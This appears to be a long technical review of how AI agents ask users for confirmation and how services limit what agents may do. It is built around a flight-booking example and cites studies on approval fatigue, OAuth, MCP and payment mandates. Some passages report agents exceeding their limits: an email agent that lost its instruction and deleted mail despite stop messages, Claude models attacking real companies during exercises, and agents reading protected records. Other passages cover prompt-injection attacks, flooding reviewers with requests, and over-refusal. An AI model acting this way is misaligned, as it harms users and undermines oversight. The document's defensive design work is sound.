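*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to find the elements that two lists share. If both lists contain 2 twice, it is unclear whether the result should contain it once or twice. A user who has never thought about this can still choose when shown the two possible results.

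In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) tested the method with 15 programmers. Each programmer did three tasks, using a different assistant for each. The first assistant showed five programs, one of them correct. The second began by asking whether two tests were right. The third showed the same test inputs and asked the programmer to supply the outputs.

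| Measure | No tests | Judge the tests | Supply the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of correct answers | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Mental effort, out of 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Time in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |

Judging tests clearly improved accuracy, and both versions reduced effort. The other differences in accuracy and those in time could be due to chance. The conditions also favoured the method, because the researchers had chosen tests that were sure to rule out at least one wrong program.

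One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, starting from 0. All the programmers who saw the list 1, 2, 4, 6 with the answer 0 accepted it. When programmers had to supply the answer themselves, half wrote 3. A mistake like this makes the system discard the correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential to let people skip a test.

Lahiri argues that only the user can say whether a specification is right, and shows how a plausible one can fail. One task was to find the elements shared by two lists. Experts had rated a specification for it as strong, but it required only that every element in the result appear in both lists, with no repeats, so an empty result would satisfy it. Similarly, an airline's search could satisfy the rule "every flight costs less than $400" by returning no flights.

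The airline could use example flights to settle what "nothing too expensive" means, but each pair should differ in only one respect besides price. If the user rejects a $520 flight to Newark on 15 December, the service agent can't tell whether the price, the airport or the date was wrong. If the user chooses between two flights to JFK on the same day, a $380 flight with a layover and a $520 nonstop, the choice shows whether a nonstop is worth another $140 to them. That choice does not set a price limit for later bookings.

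## Asking a person to confirm

A read-back can't help if both agents misread the request in the same way. Before the airline takes any money, the calling agent can show the user the exact purchase and wait for confirmation. Confirmation is a person's explicit approval of a specific action before the agent carries it out.

### Which actions need a confirmation

An agent should ask the user to confirm an action that the user can't undo, that costs a lot, or that affects other people, such as a companion on the same booking. It should also ask if an important value is weakly grounded, meaning it rests on little more than the agent's guess. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) gives a similar list (actions that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's ordinary scope) and suggests that logging low-risk steps and checking them afterwards may be enough. Ji and colleagues would add changes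 to shared control systems to the list of actions that need confirmation.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey, found that software practitioners weigh an action's scope and risk when they grant an agent permission. They also care whether the action matches what they wanted and whether they can undo it.

OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, sorted actions into three levels, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). It asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

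For the flight request, this means a confirmation before buying a non-refundable ticket, but not before a search or a cheap hold.

The timing and level of detail of a confirmation request also matter. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that asking after an irreversible action only notifies the person, and that a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch a wrong value in a later step. A user could approve "search, hold the best seat, then buy it" without seeing the date.

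Long tasks may need several confirmations. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people monitored simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images or played a cooking game. Confirming at well-chosen points during the task cut completion time by 13.54% compared with confirming only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. An agent that books a flight and a hotel should therefore confirm the flight before it chooses the hotel dates.

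### What the prompt should show

A poor prompt would be "Book flight to New York?" with buttons for yes and no, which only repeats the request, like the bad read-back. A better prompt would be:

```text
Buy this ticket?

Los Angeles (LAX) to New York (JFK)
Leaves Tuesday 8 December 2026 at 08:15, arrives at 16:40
One adult, economy, one way, no checked bag

$380 including taxes, charged to your card now
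No refund and no changes after purchase

I assumed that "next Tuesday" means 8 December. Your meeting in Manhattan is on 16 December. You didn't name an airport or give a price limit, so I also assumed that JFK is acceptable and $380 is not too expensive.

[Buy for $380]  [Change date]  [See other flights]  [Cancel]
```

The airline can supply the flight, price and refund terms, but the calling agent has to add the meeting date. A user who sees the two dates side by side has a good chance of noticing that the flight is a week early.

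If a confirmation prompt doesn't list the agent's assumptions, it can come at the right moment and still leave the user unaware of the choice that matters. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Operator asked participants before it placed an order, but they were frustrated that it had already picked among several valid options without consulting them.

The two middle buttons let the user correct the booking without starting again. Some participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) wanted this option when the agent asked for approval, because they could only accept or reject its suggestion.

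Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The first shows how easily people miss an agent's assumption. An agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 completed attempts were wrong, most often because the agent had estimated a youth price it couldn't find. Only half of the participants affected noticed.

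The third study tested whether listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions would help. Each participant judged four finished answers with the list and four without it, and half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time to spot a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

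People made only two more correct judgements out of 48 with the list, so it mainly made them faster and, when they were wrong, more confident. The researchers suspect that green check marks beside the requirements added to this confidence, because some of the marks were wrong. The participants were checking finished answers, so the results may not apply fully to a short prompt before a purchase. The prompt should still list assumptions, because users can't correct an assumption they never see. It should not put a check mark beside a value nobody has verified.

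### How often people approve

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Ji and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to the Singapore Consensus, Perplexity also considers this fatigue a core weakness of confirmation prompts.

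Most of an agent's actions are fine, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If an agent misread 2% of requests, a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of its actions. To measure reviewers' attention, researchers have to know which actions were wrong.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may give them more to disagree with, or may be wrong more often. Engineers using HULA, another coding system, approved 82% of its plans. *Waypoint* (2026), which reports that figure, warns that approval doesn't show how carefully someone read a plan, and that reviewing a plausible plan can increase misplaced trust.

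### What people catch

Anthropic tested whether people pay attention to permission prompts by having 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

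The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also used the results to justify making auto mode the default. But even if real users caught three times as many of these commands, they would still miss more than half.

People did much better in an experiment on everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent attempted 18 actions, and 7 of them went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass. The study compared three designs:

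| Design | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allows some actions and sends the rest to the user | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user sets "allow", "ask" or "never" rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The rules did worst because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan couldn't determine why. Setting a rule may have made people feel protected already, but Yan did not test this. Participants reported a strong feeling of control in all three designs, so that feeling is poor evidence of protection.

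An approval in this experiment isn't always a mistake. When users had to decide on each action individually, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many people might welcome, while 32% approved the lounge pass. The day was also scripted, with no real money at stake.

Participants probably caught more here than in Anthropic's test because 7 of the 18 actions were unrequested, the prompts described each action in plain language, and the session was short. Anthropic's test had one bad command among many routine ones. A booking service's prompts are rarely wrong, which makes it more like Anthropic's test, but it can describe its actions as plainly as Yan did.

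People can check an agent's work actively and still check the wrong things. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw coding agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they were about equally confident whether or not they found defects. Similarly, someone confirming a flight might carefully check the fare and baggage terms without comparing the date with the calendar.

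Reviewing plans may prevent some errors without making people better at catching the rest. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but participants' ability to stop such actions once visible did not improve as much.

### Whether agents ask for approval

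Confirmation also depends on the agent asking for it. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated versions of nine everyday apps, including Amazon, Gmail and Venmo. In 102 of the benchmark's 516 tasks, the agent had to seek confirmation only under certain conditions. In one, the user wants to buy what their brother has asked for, and tells the agent to check with the user if the money he sent doesn't match the total price. A language model plays the user and answers only from a fixed set of facts.

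To succeed, an agent had to ask every required question and leave the apps in the correct state. The table shows results on the confirmation tasks for agents that act by writing code, which generally did better than those using ordinary tool calls. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested.

| Model | Required confirmations requested | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.6% | 67.7% |
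| GLM 5.1 | 76.6% | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.1% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.1% | 58.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 77.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75.1% | 48.0% |

All six models missed about a quarter of the required confirmations. Of the questions they did ask, 27% to 36% were ones the benchmark didn't call for, although some of those may have been reasonable. In one task that tests for needless questions, the user wants a coffee maker within a price limit and suitable ones are available. An agent that asks anyway is told it didn't have to.

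In many of the confirmation tasks, the user states when to ask, so the results mostly measure how well agents follow that instruction. They are weaker evidence of whether an agent would recognise a risky purchase on its own. On the tasks with an ambiguous request, where the agent had to notice the problem without being told, the same agents asked only 43% to 62% of the required questions.

### An instruction to confirm that disappeared

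In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and not to act until she said so. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, she explained that the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness shortens the conversation to fit what the model can read. The agent lost her instruction as a result.

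The agent began deleting email in bulk. Yue's screenshot shows her sending messages such as "Stop don't do anything" while it carried on. She had to run to the computer to stop it. Fortune (2026) reports that the same setup had worked on a test inbox for weeks.

How much the agent deleted is less clear. Fortune writes that it deleted the entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails. One command in the screenshot targets only messages older than 15 February that were not on a list to keep. The account of the cause comes from Yue herself.

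The instruction to confirm existed only as text in the conversation, so nothing enforced it once the text was gone. Software outside the model should block the purchase until it has a recorded approval. The record should cover the exact flight and price, so that approval for one ticket can't authorise another. Signed mandates are one way to make such a record.

### How many prompts to show

Suppose an airline's service agent handles 1,000 actions and misreads 20 of them. The airline could ask users to confirm all 1,000 actions, or only the 100 it considers riskiest. The figures below are invented for illustration.

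| | Prompt on every action | Prompt on the 100 riskiest |
|---|---|---|
| Misread actions shown to users | 20 | 15 |
| Share that users notice | 50% | 80% |
| Errors caught | 10 | 12 |
| Errors users approve | 10 | 3 |
| Errors users never see | 0 | 5 |

The smaller set catches more errors only if we assume that most errors fall among the 100 riskiest actions and that users pay more attention when they see fewer prompts. If the 100 actions contain 15 errors, users must notice more than two thirds of them to catch more than they would if prompted on every action. If they still notice only 50%, they catch 7 or 8. If they notice 80%, the 100 actions must contain at least 13 errors for the smaller set to catch more.

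The evidence on attention is mixed. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test suggests that people pay less attention over long runs of prompts. But in Yan's experiment, people who saw 10 prompts blocked slightly fewer unrequested actions than those who saw 18. That session may have been too short for fatigue to matter. Neither study supports a figure as high as 80%. At the rates in Anthropic's test, prompting on everything in a long session would catch about 1 of the 20 errors, and prompting on the riskiest 100 would catch 2 or 3 if attention stayed at its early level.

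The assumption that 75% of the errors fall in the riskiest 10% of actions is also optimistic. When Ye and colleagues tested an uncertainty score on small models, only about half of the wrong calls fell in the most uncertain 30%. The model in Yan's experiment did better, sending all 7 unrequested actions to the user, but it sent 10 of the 18 actions in total.

The calculation also treats every error as equally harmful. An airline should instead rank actions by expected loss, so that a probable mistake in a $2 hold ranks below an unlikely one in a $2,000 purchase. The airline should also count the time users spend confirming actions. Participants who approved every action in Yan's experiment spent about 8 seconds on each. At that rate, 1,000 prompts would take more than two hours, and 100 would take about 13 minutes.

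*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that sending the reviewer too many actions for approval can reduce safety. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with harmless requests before a harmful one.

### How MCP signals risk

The calling agent's software, or client, needs some way to tell which tool calls are risky. In MCP, a server can attach annotations to each tool. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes four that concern a tool's behaviour:

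| Annotation | What it tells the client | Assumed if absent |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Whether the tool leaves everything unchanged | No |
| destructiveHint | Whether its changes can destroy something, as opposed to only adding | Yes |
| idempotentHint | Whether repeating the same call is safe | No |
| openWorldHint | Whether it deals with outside people or systems | Yes |

A client might run a read-only search without confirmation but ask for it before a destructive call. By default, a tool without annotations counts as potentially destructive. However, many servers leave the annotations out, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

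The server writes the annotations for its own tools, and nothing in the protocol checks them. A malicious server could mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. The specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol also distinguishes a hint, which informs a decision, from a contract, which is enforced. If a client needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out, it should use network controls or an isolated environment.

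Even an accurate annotation may not trigger a confirmation when one is needed. Servers are advised to mark additive tools as non-destructive. An airline could truthfully apply that label to a tool that buys non-refundable tickets, because a purchase adds a booking and deletes nothing. None of the four hints covers cost or refunds. An annotation also applies to the whole tool, so a $2 hold and a $380 purchase get the same annotation if one tool does both.

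A client could instead classify tools by what they do, such as spending money or deleting something. Yan had Claude Sonnet 5 do this from each tool's name, description and input schema. In a simulation, rules meant to block whole categories missed 14% of the tools in them. This method also relies on text supplied by the server. To be sure of catching purchases, a client should keep its own list of tools that can spend money and require confirmation for them regardless of their annotations.

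### The case for fewer prompts

The strongest evidence for fewer confirmation prompts is that people stop reading them and then turn them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is observational, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

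In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. They found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer that offered little transparency or control. In ChatGPT's chat mode, they found no way to approve actions in advance.

But an automated reviewer could miss a booking for the wrong Tuesday, and the user may be the only one who knows the right date. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Yan's results also show that fewer prompts can mean less protection, since people blocked the most unrequested actions when they were asked to approve every action.

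Both sides can be right if the service removes routine prompts and keeps the important ones. For the flight request, that leaves one prompt at purchase, showing the date, airport, fare and refund terms. For actions the user can reverse, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. A calling agent could buy a fully refundable ticket this way, but it shouldn't buy a non-refundable one, because a user who was asleep when the message arrived would have a ticket they hadn't confirmed and couldn't refund.

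## Limiting what a request can authorise

Suppose the user has confirmed one ticket, from Los Angeles to JFK on Tuesday 15 December for $380. The service agent needs a credential to buy it, which may allow much more than one purchase. A credential's scope is the set of actions and resources it allows. A narrow scope can stop a misread request from becoming a wrong purchase, even if no person or model notices the mistake.

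### One address for every operation

With a typed interface, an airline can match each operation to a scope:

| Typed operation | Scope it requires |
|---|---|
| search_flights | flights:read |
| hold_fare | holds:create |
| buy_ticket | tickets:buy |
| cancel_booking | bookings:cancel |

The server compares the operation's name with the caller's credential before running the operation. A calling agent that has only the "flights:read" permission can't buy a ticket, even if it badly misunderstands the user.

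At a natural language endpoint, every request goes to the same address. The software in front of the service agent can check that the caller may send messages, but it can't distinguish a fare request from a cancellation request until a model has interpreted the message. If the airline treats access to the endpoint as permission for any request, the caller can in effect use every operation the service agent can perform.

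NLIP leaves this problem to each service. Ecma International's standard has no message field that names an operation or a scope. A message can carry an authentication token, but only the endpoint that created the token can interpret it. A companion standard, *Security profiles for Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP)* (ECMA-434, 2025), sets mandatory security requirements. According to Ecma International, the companion standard's three progressive profiles cover encrypted transport, authentication, authorization and protection against hostile instructions. But it doesn't specify how to implement them, so two conforming airlines could put very different limits on what the same sentence can authorise.

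The airline can move the check to after the model has interpreted the request. The service agent already has to turn the sentence into typed calls to the booking system, which can check each call against a scope. This works only if the booking system checks the right party's authority.

### The confused deputy problem

A confused deputy is a program with broad authority that uses it for someone who lacks that authority. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) explain that agents bring the problem back because the user who makes a request, the model that chooses an action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that carries out the action may all be separate.

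Suppose the airline's service agent can change any customer's booking. The user's calling agent asks it to book the flight on the 15th and "put Sam on the same one". Sam, a colleague, already has a ticket for the 8th, which the user has no right to change. The service agent changes Sam's ticket, and the booking system accepts the change because the request carries the service agent's credential. There was no attack, and the service agent may even have understood the calling agent correctly.

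*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested whether agents notice such cases. It gave 11 model configurations 100 pairs of workplace tasks. The request was almost always identical within a pair, but company records made it permissible in only one version. An agent passed only if it did the permitted work and caused no harm in the other version.

The best configuration, GPT 6.2 Astra, passed 59.8% of pairs, and Gemini 4 Neon passed 59.3%. Astra refused 31.8% of legitimate requests, while Neon never carried out a forbidden action such as a payment but opened protected records before checking whether it was allowed to in 34.3% of the unauthorised versions. Across all models, such early reads made up 78.3% of violations. An airline's agent could make the same mistake by opening Sam's booking to find the date, even if it then refused to change the booking.

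These rates don't measure how often agents fail at everyday work, because the researchers used earlier model runs to choose hard tasks. They also wrote a separate set of tasks and finalised it before testing any model. On the 12 tasks in that set that restricted what agents could read, four models passed between 30.6% and 86.1% of pairs. When the prompt named the checks to make but didn't give their results, all four passed at least 97.2%. The airline should therefore list the checks in its service agent's instructions, for example that it must confirm who owns a booking before opening it. Zhao and Lin treat the agent's judgement as one layer of defence alongside technical enforcement.

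### Tying authority to the user

The booking system can prevent the change to Sam's ticket by checking the user's permissions as well as the service agent's. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested this kind of fix in a simulated company, where one agent passed an employee's question to a specialist agent with access to restricted records. Across ten models, restricted information reached an employee who wasn't entitled to it in 70 of 90 runs. The specialist never asked what the employee was allowed to see, although it could have.

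The researchers then changed the workflow to send the employee's permissions with the question. In 20 new runs, no restricted information leaked and the employee always got an answer. The retest used only one model setup, but the result plausibly holds for others because the restriction no longer depends on the specialist asking.

*Bounded Agents* sets out a rule for combining permissions when one party delegates to another. As *Bounded Agents* (2026) defines it, the result keeps only what both parties may do and adds together everything that either is forbidden to do:

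```text
allowed   = allowed to the user ∩ allowed to the service agent
forbidden = forbidden to the user ∪ forbidden to the service agent
```

The service agent is allowed to change any booking, but the user is allowed to change only their own, so the agent can change only the user's bookings when acting on the user's request. Passing the request through a travel agency's agent as well can narrow these permissions but can't widen them.

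### OAuth scopes and detailed grants

OAuth 2.0 is the usual way to give software limited access to an account without sharing a password. The user approves one or more scopes, and the software receives an access token that it presents with each request. MCP's authorization rules build on OAuth. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) describes extensions that help with delegation. One restricts a token to one service, so a token for an airline won't work at a hotel. Another, token exchange, lets a new token record that one party is acting for another. An IETF draft also combines existing standards for agents instead of inventing new protocols.

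An ordinary scope is still too broad for booking the flight. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that OAuth scopes cover an operation but not its values. A bank can ask the user to let an agent make transfers, but the scope doesn't record that the user wants to send $100 to Bob. Similarly, a "tickets:buy" scope would let the agent buy a $2,000 ticket to London.

Rich Authorization Requests, the OAuth extension published as RFC 9396, can carry the missing details. The airline defines a type of grant and its fields, and the calling agent fills them in:

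```json
[
  {
    "type": "flight_purchase",
    "actions": ["buy"],
    "tickets": 1,
    "origin": "LAX",
    "destination": "JFK",
    "departure_date": "2026-12-15",
    "total_price_below_usd": 400
  }
]
```

The airline's authorization server shows these limits to the user and, if the user agrees, issues a token for them. If the service agent later reads "next Tuesday" as 8 December, the booking system refuses the purchase because the date doesn't match.

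The grant doesn't protect the user if the calling agent fills in the wrong date and the user approves it. The booking system would then accept a ticket for the 8th and reject the one the user wanted. The example also has no field for refunds, so a non-refundable ticket would fit it. Agents in AM-Bench rarely worked out unstated constraints, so if the user never buys non-refundable fares, the grant needs a field that excludes them.

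Sharma and colleagues object that Rich Authorization Requests don't suit tasks with many steps, because each call needs its own grant and the user has to approve values that may not exist yet. Their example is paying a quarter of a credit card balance, where nobody knows the amount until the card company returns the balance. The objection matters less for a single ticket, because the user can approve a price limit before the agent finds a flight. It would matter more for a whole trip, where the hotel dates depend on the flight.

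### Grants that end with the task

A token that lasts for months can authorise purchases long after the user has forgotten about it. The airline could issue one that expires after 15 minutes or the first purchase, whichever comes first.

A short-lived token can still grant broad permissions. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) describes an experiment comparing several kinds of credential, including a token that names the right user and task and has an expiry time, but doesn't limit actions or resources. Until it expires, an agent could use such a token to cancel every booking in the account. The study's narrower token lists the permitted actions and resources, and the service checks both before it acts. The researchers wrote these permissions by hand, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could work them out from the user's words.

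A limit on the whole task is also hard to enforce by checking each token separately. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to buy one item and delegates the purchase to two other agents. Each can buy one item without breaking its own limit, so together they can buy two. A retry can have the same effect if the first purchase went through and only the reply was lost.

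To prevent this, the airline can keep one record of the grant and reserve the single ticket for one agent before that agent tries to buy it. Each attempt should carry the same identifier, so the booking system can recognise a repeat. But an agent that receives no reply may try a different flight, which the system could mistake for a new purchase. The record should therefore count tickets under the grant, whichever flight they are for. If the airline doesn't know whether the first attempt succeeded, it has to find out before releasing the reservation. Revoking the grant would block a retry, but it wouldn't cancel a purchase already under way.

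Surapani and colleagues list limits on combined actions among the main unsolved problems in agent authorization. The flight is an easy case because one airline can keep the count. To enforce a $1,000 budget for a trip, the airline, the hotel and the car rental company would have to share a record of spending, or a payment provider would have to keep one for all of them.

### Payment mandates

A payment mandate is a signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes how Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) ties mandates to the contents of a transaction with a hash, a short value computed from those contents. If someone changes a detail such as the price or flight after the user signs, the hash no longer matches. The protocol also returns receipts as a record of the payment.

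AP2's first release, in September 2025, had three mandates. For the flight, they would work like this:

| Mandate | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Intent mandate, signed before the agent shops | The user's limits, such as one ticket to JFK on 15 December for under $400 | Which flight to buy, and the meaning of any limit given only in words, such as "nothing too expensive" |
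| Cart mandate, signed when the user sees the basket | The exact flight, passenger and price | Whether it is the flight the user meant |
| Payment mandate, for the card network and bank | The payment, and the fact that an agent took part | Whether the ticket fits the user's request |

A cart mandate gives the airline good evidence that the user approved this ticket, but weaker evidence that they checked the date, since people approve most of the prompts they see. An intent mandate lets the agent buy while the user is asleep, but signing it doesn't remove any ambiguity in its wording. If the only date in it is "next Tuesday", the signature proves who wrote those words but doesn't establish which Tuesday they meant.

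A valid mandate could also authorise the same purchase twice. *Provable Authority* cites later work by Lan and colleagues that adds a rule to AP2 making each mandate single-use. The rule prevents repeat purchases, but a mandate for the wrong flight would still authorise that purchase once.

### Turning written permissions into policy

Few users will fill in a grant by hand, so several projects use a model to turn their words into rules that ordinary software can enforce. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), an early proposal, argues that a service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for its actions. It also proposes translating permissions written in ordinary language into access rules that people can audit.

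Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built and tested a system of this kind:

1. A model reads the user's task and the list of tools, and writes rules for which tools the agent may call and with what values.
2. Ordinary code checks every call against the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows.
3. As the agent learns more, the model can propose new rules.
4. A logic solver compares the new rules with the old ones. If they allow nothing extra, they take effect at once. If they allow even one more call, they need approval.

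For the flight, a rule might be:

```text
allow buy_ticket when destination = "JFK"
                  and date = "2026-12-15"
                  and total_price < 400
```

The last step matters because the agent reads emails, web pages and other outside material that may contain hostile instructions. If one of these misleads the model into proposing broader rules, the solver still detects the change. Only 6% of updates in one benchmark needed approval, so a person could review them without being prompted for every call.

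Sharma and colleagues have each service derive its own rules from the task. The user signs the task's text, and a model at each service translates it into a short program in a restricted language. Ordinary software turns the program into exact checks. Services also sign the values they return, so other services can verify them. In the credit card example, if the card company returns a signed balance of $1,200, the bank accepts a payment of $300 but not $301. Calls that fail the checks go to the user for approval. Because each service translates the task itself, it has to see the full text, which may be more than the user wants an airline to know.

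The table shows the measured effects of both systems. In Progent's tests, the unwanted calls came from hostile instructions in the material the agent read. Sharma and colleagues created the unwanted calls themselves by changing amounts or recipients, calling unrelated tools or skipping conditions.

| System and test | Unwanted actions | Legitimate work |
|---|---|---|
| Progent on AgentDojo | Successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | Task success stayed about the same |
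| Progent on ASB | Successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9% | Task success stayed about the same |
| Sharma and colleagues, original tasks | The system stopped all 634 unwanted calls | 71 of 100 tasks ran without asking the user |
| Sharma and colleagues, tasks with the missing details added | The system stopped all 634 unwanted calls | All 100 tasks ran without asking the user |

Progent's main results don't depend on a careful user, because the researchers approved every broader rule automatically. On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded when a person reviewed the rules, and even the first set of rules, with no later updates, cut the attack success rate to 2.5%. Enforced limits can therefore prevent much harm without stopping useful work.

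But these tests provide little evidence about ambiguity. They measured whether the systems stopped actions that clearly didn't belong to the task, and a booking for the wrong Tuesday closely resembles the task. The closest evidence comes from the 29 original tasks that Sharma and colleagues' system sent back to the user. Some lacked a detail, such as the time for a reminder or the new amount of a rent payment. The system left the missing value open and asked the user for it. An airline would want the same for an unclear date.

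### When the translation misreads the user

Sharma and colleagues assume that the user's task is unambiguous and treat ambiguity as a separate problem. They argue that a translation error would rarely let a wrong call through, because the faulty rule would have to match the faulty call by chance. This is convincing for a garbled account number but less so for "next Tuesday", which the calling agent and the airline's model could easily both wrongly interpret as 8 December. The rule and the call would match, and the airline would sell the wrong ticket without asking anyone.

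Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous task can lead Progent to write rules that allow too much. In an outside assessment, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the broader point that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules.

Other research also finds that interpretation is the weak step. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) concludes that interpreting the language is harder than writing the policy code, and warns that a missing constraint can give people too much access. *CAPMAS* (2026) reports a system that predicts which permissions a request needs. Its best model chose exactly the right set about 91% of the time on average. Otherwise, an agent could lack a permission it needed or have one it didn't need.

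Comparing each rule with the sentence it came from can reveal such errors. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a rule that covers a "patient record" when the sentence mentions only "patient MID". An airline could make a similar mistake by turning "you can change my seat" into permission to change the booking. In a test, a model that compared rules with sentences found 94.6% of 650 errors inserted into sets of rules. But the most common error in the output of a real translation system was recording a permission or duty as something else, which left no rule for the model to compare. Separate checks written in code caught some of these errors. An airline would therefore also need to check that every limit in the user's words has a rule.

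Even when a policy is correct, the credential sent to the service can also leave out its limits. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the written policy records this correctly. The system then issues a credential that allows sending any mail, and the mail service accepts a message to Bob. The same would happen if the airline recorded "one ticket to JFK on 15 December for under $400" but gave its service agent a token for "tickets:buy". To prevent this, either the booking system or a component in front of it has to receive the full limits and enforce them.

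### Stated limits and enforced limits

Enforcing a limit is much more effective than telling a model about it. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) tested browser agents on pages with hostile text that led them to grant access the user hadn't asked for. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was told that only the user's task could authorise a grant, 7 of 10 unwanted grants still went through. When the service enforced this rule, none of 70 went through, although the agent sent the request every time. The service still accepted every grant that the user's task named.

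A more serious case involved no hostile text. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

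In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the name resembled that of the fictional target. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A clearer statement of the limits might have helped. Anthropic considers the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that the systems were real. It also believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

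If an airline tells its service agent that the bookings it is handling are tests but gives it a credential for the live system, a mistake could cancel a real passenger's flight. For tests, the airline should give the agent only credentials that the live system rejects.

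## Testing an endpoint and repairing its mistakes

The airline can send its service agent thousands of requests without affecting a real passenger by using credentials that work only in a test system. It has to measure more than how often the agent finishes to learn whether the endpoint is reliable enough to sell tickets.

### What to measure

| Measure | Definition | In the flight example |
|---|---|---|
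| Completion | Share of runs that produce the requested result | The user has a ticket to New York |
| Compliance | Share of runs that break none of the user's constraints | The ticket is refundable, as the user always wants |
| Success | Share of runs that achieve both | A refundable ticket to New York on the right day |
| Misreading rate | Share of runs in which the agent acts on a different task from the one meant | It books 8 December when the user meant the 15th |
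| Questions per task | Average number of questions the agent asks | It asks about the date and the airport: two |
| Needless questions | Share of questions that the request or available data already answer, or whose answer would change nothing | It asks which airport, but the airline flies only to Newark |
| Success on all k repeats | Share of requests that succeed in every one of k runs | The user gets the right ticket three times out of three |

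An endpoint can score well on one measure by doing badly on another. An agent that does nothing breaks no constraints, and an agent that asks about every detail rarely misreads a request. Completion alone is just as misleading, since every AM-Bench run that an agent finished without being told the constraints broke at least one of them.

To calculate the misreading rate, the airline has to compare the service agent's typed request with the values the user meant. Checking only the final ticket would miss some misreadings, since a misread request can still produce the right ticket.

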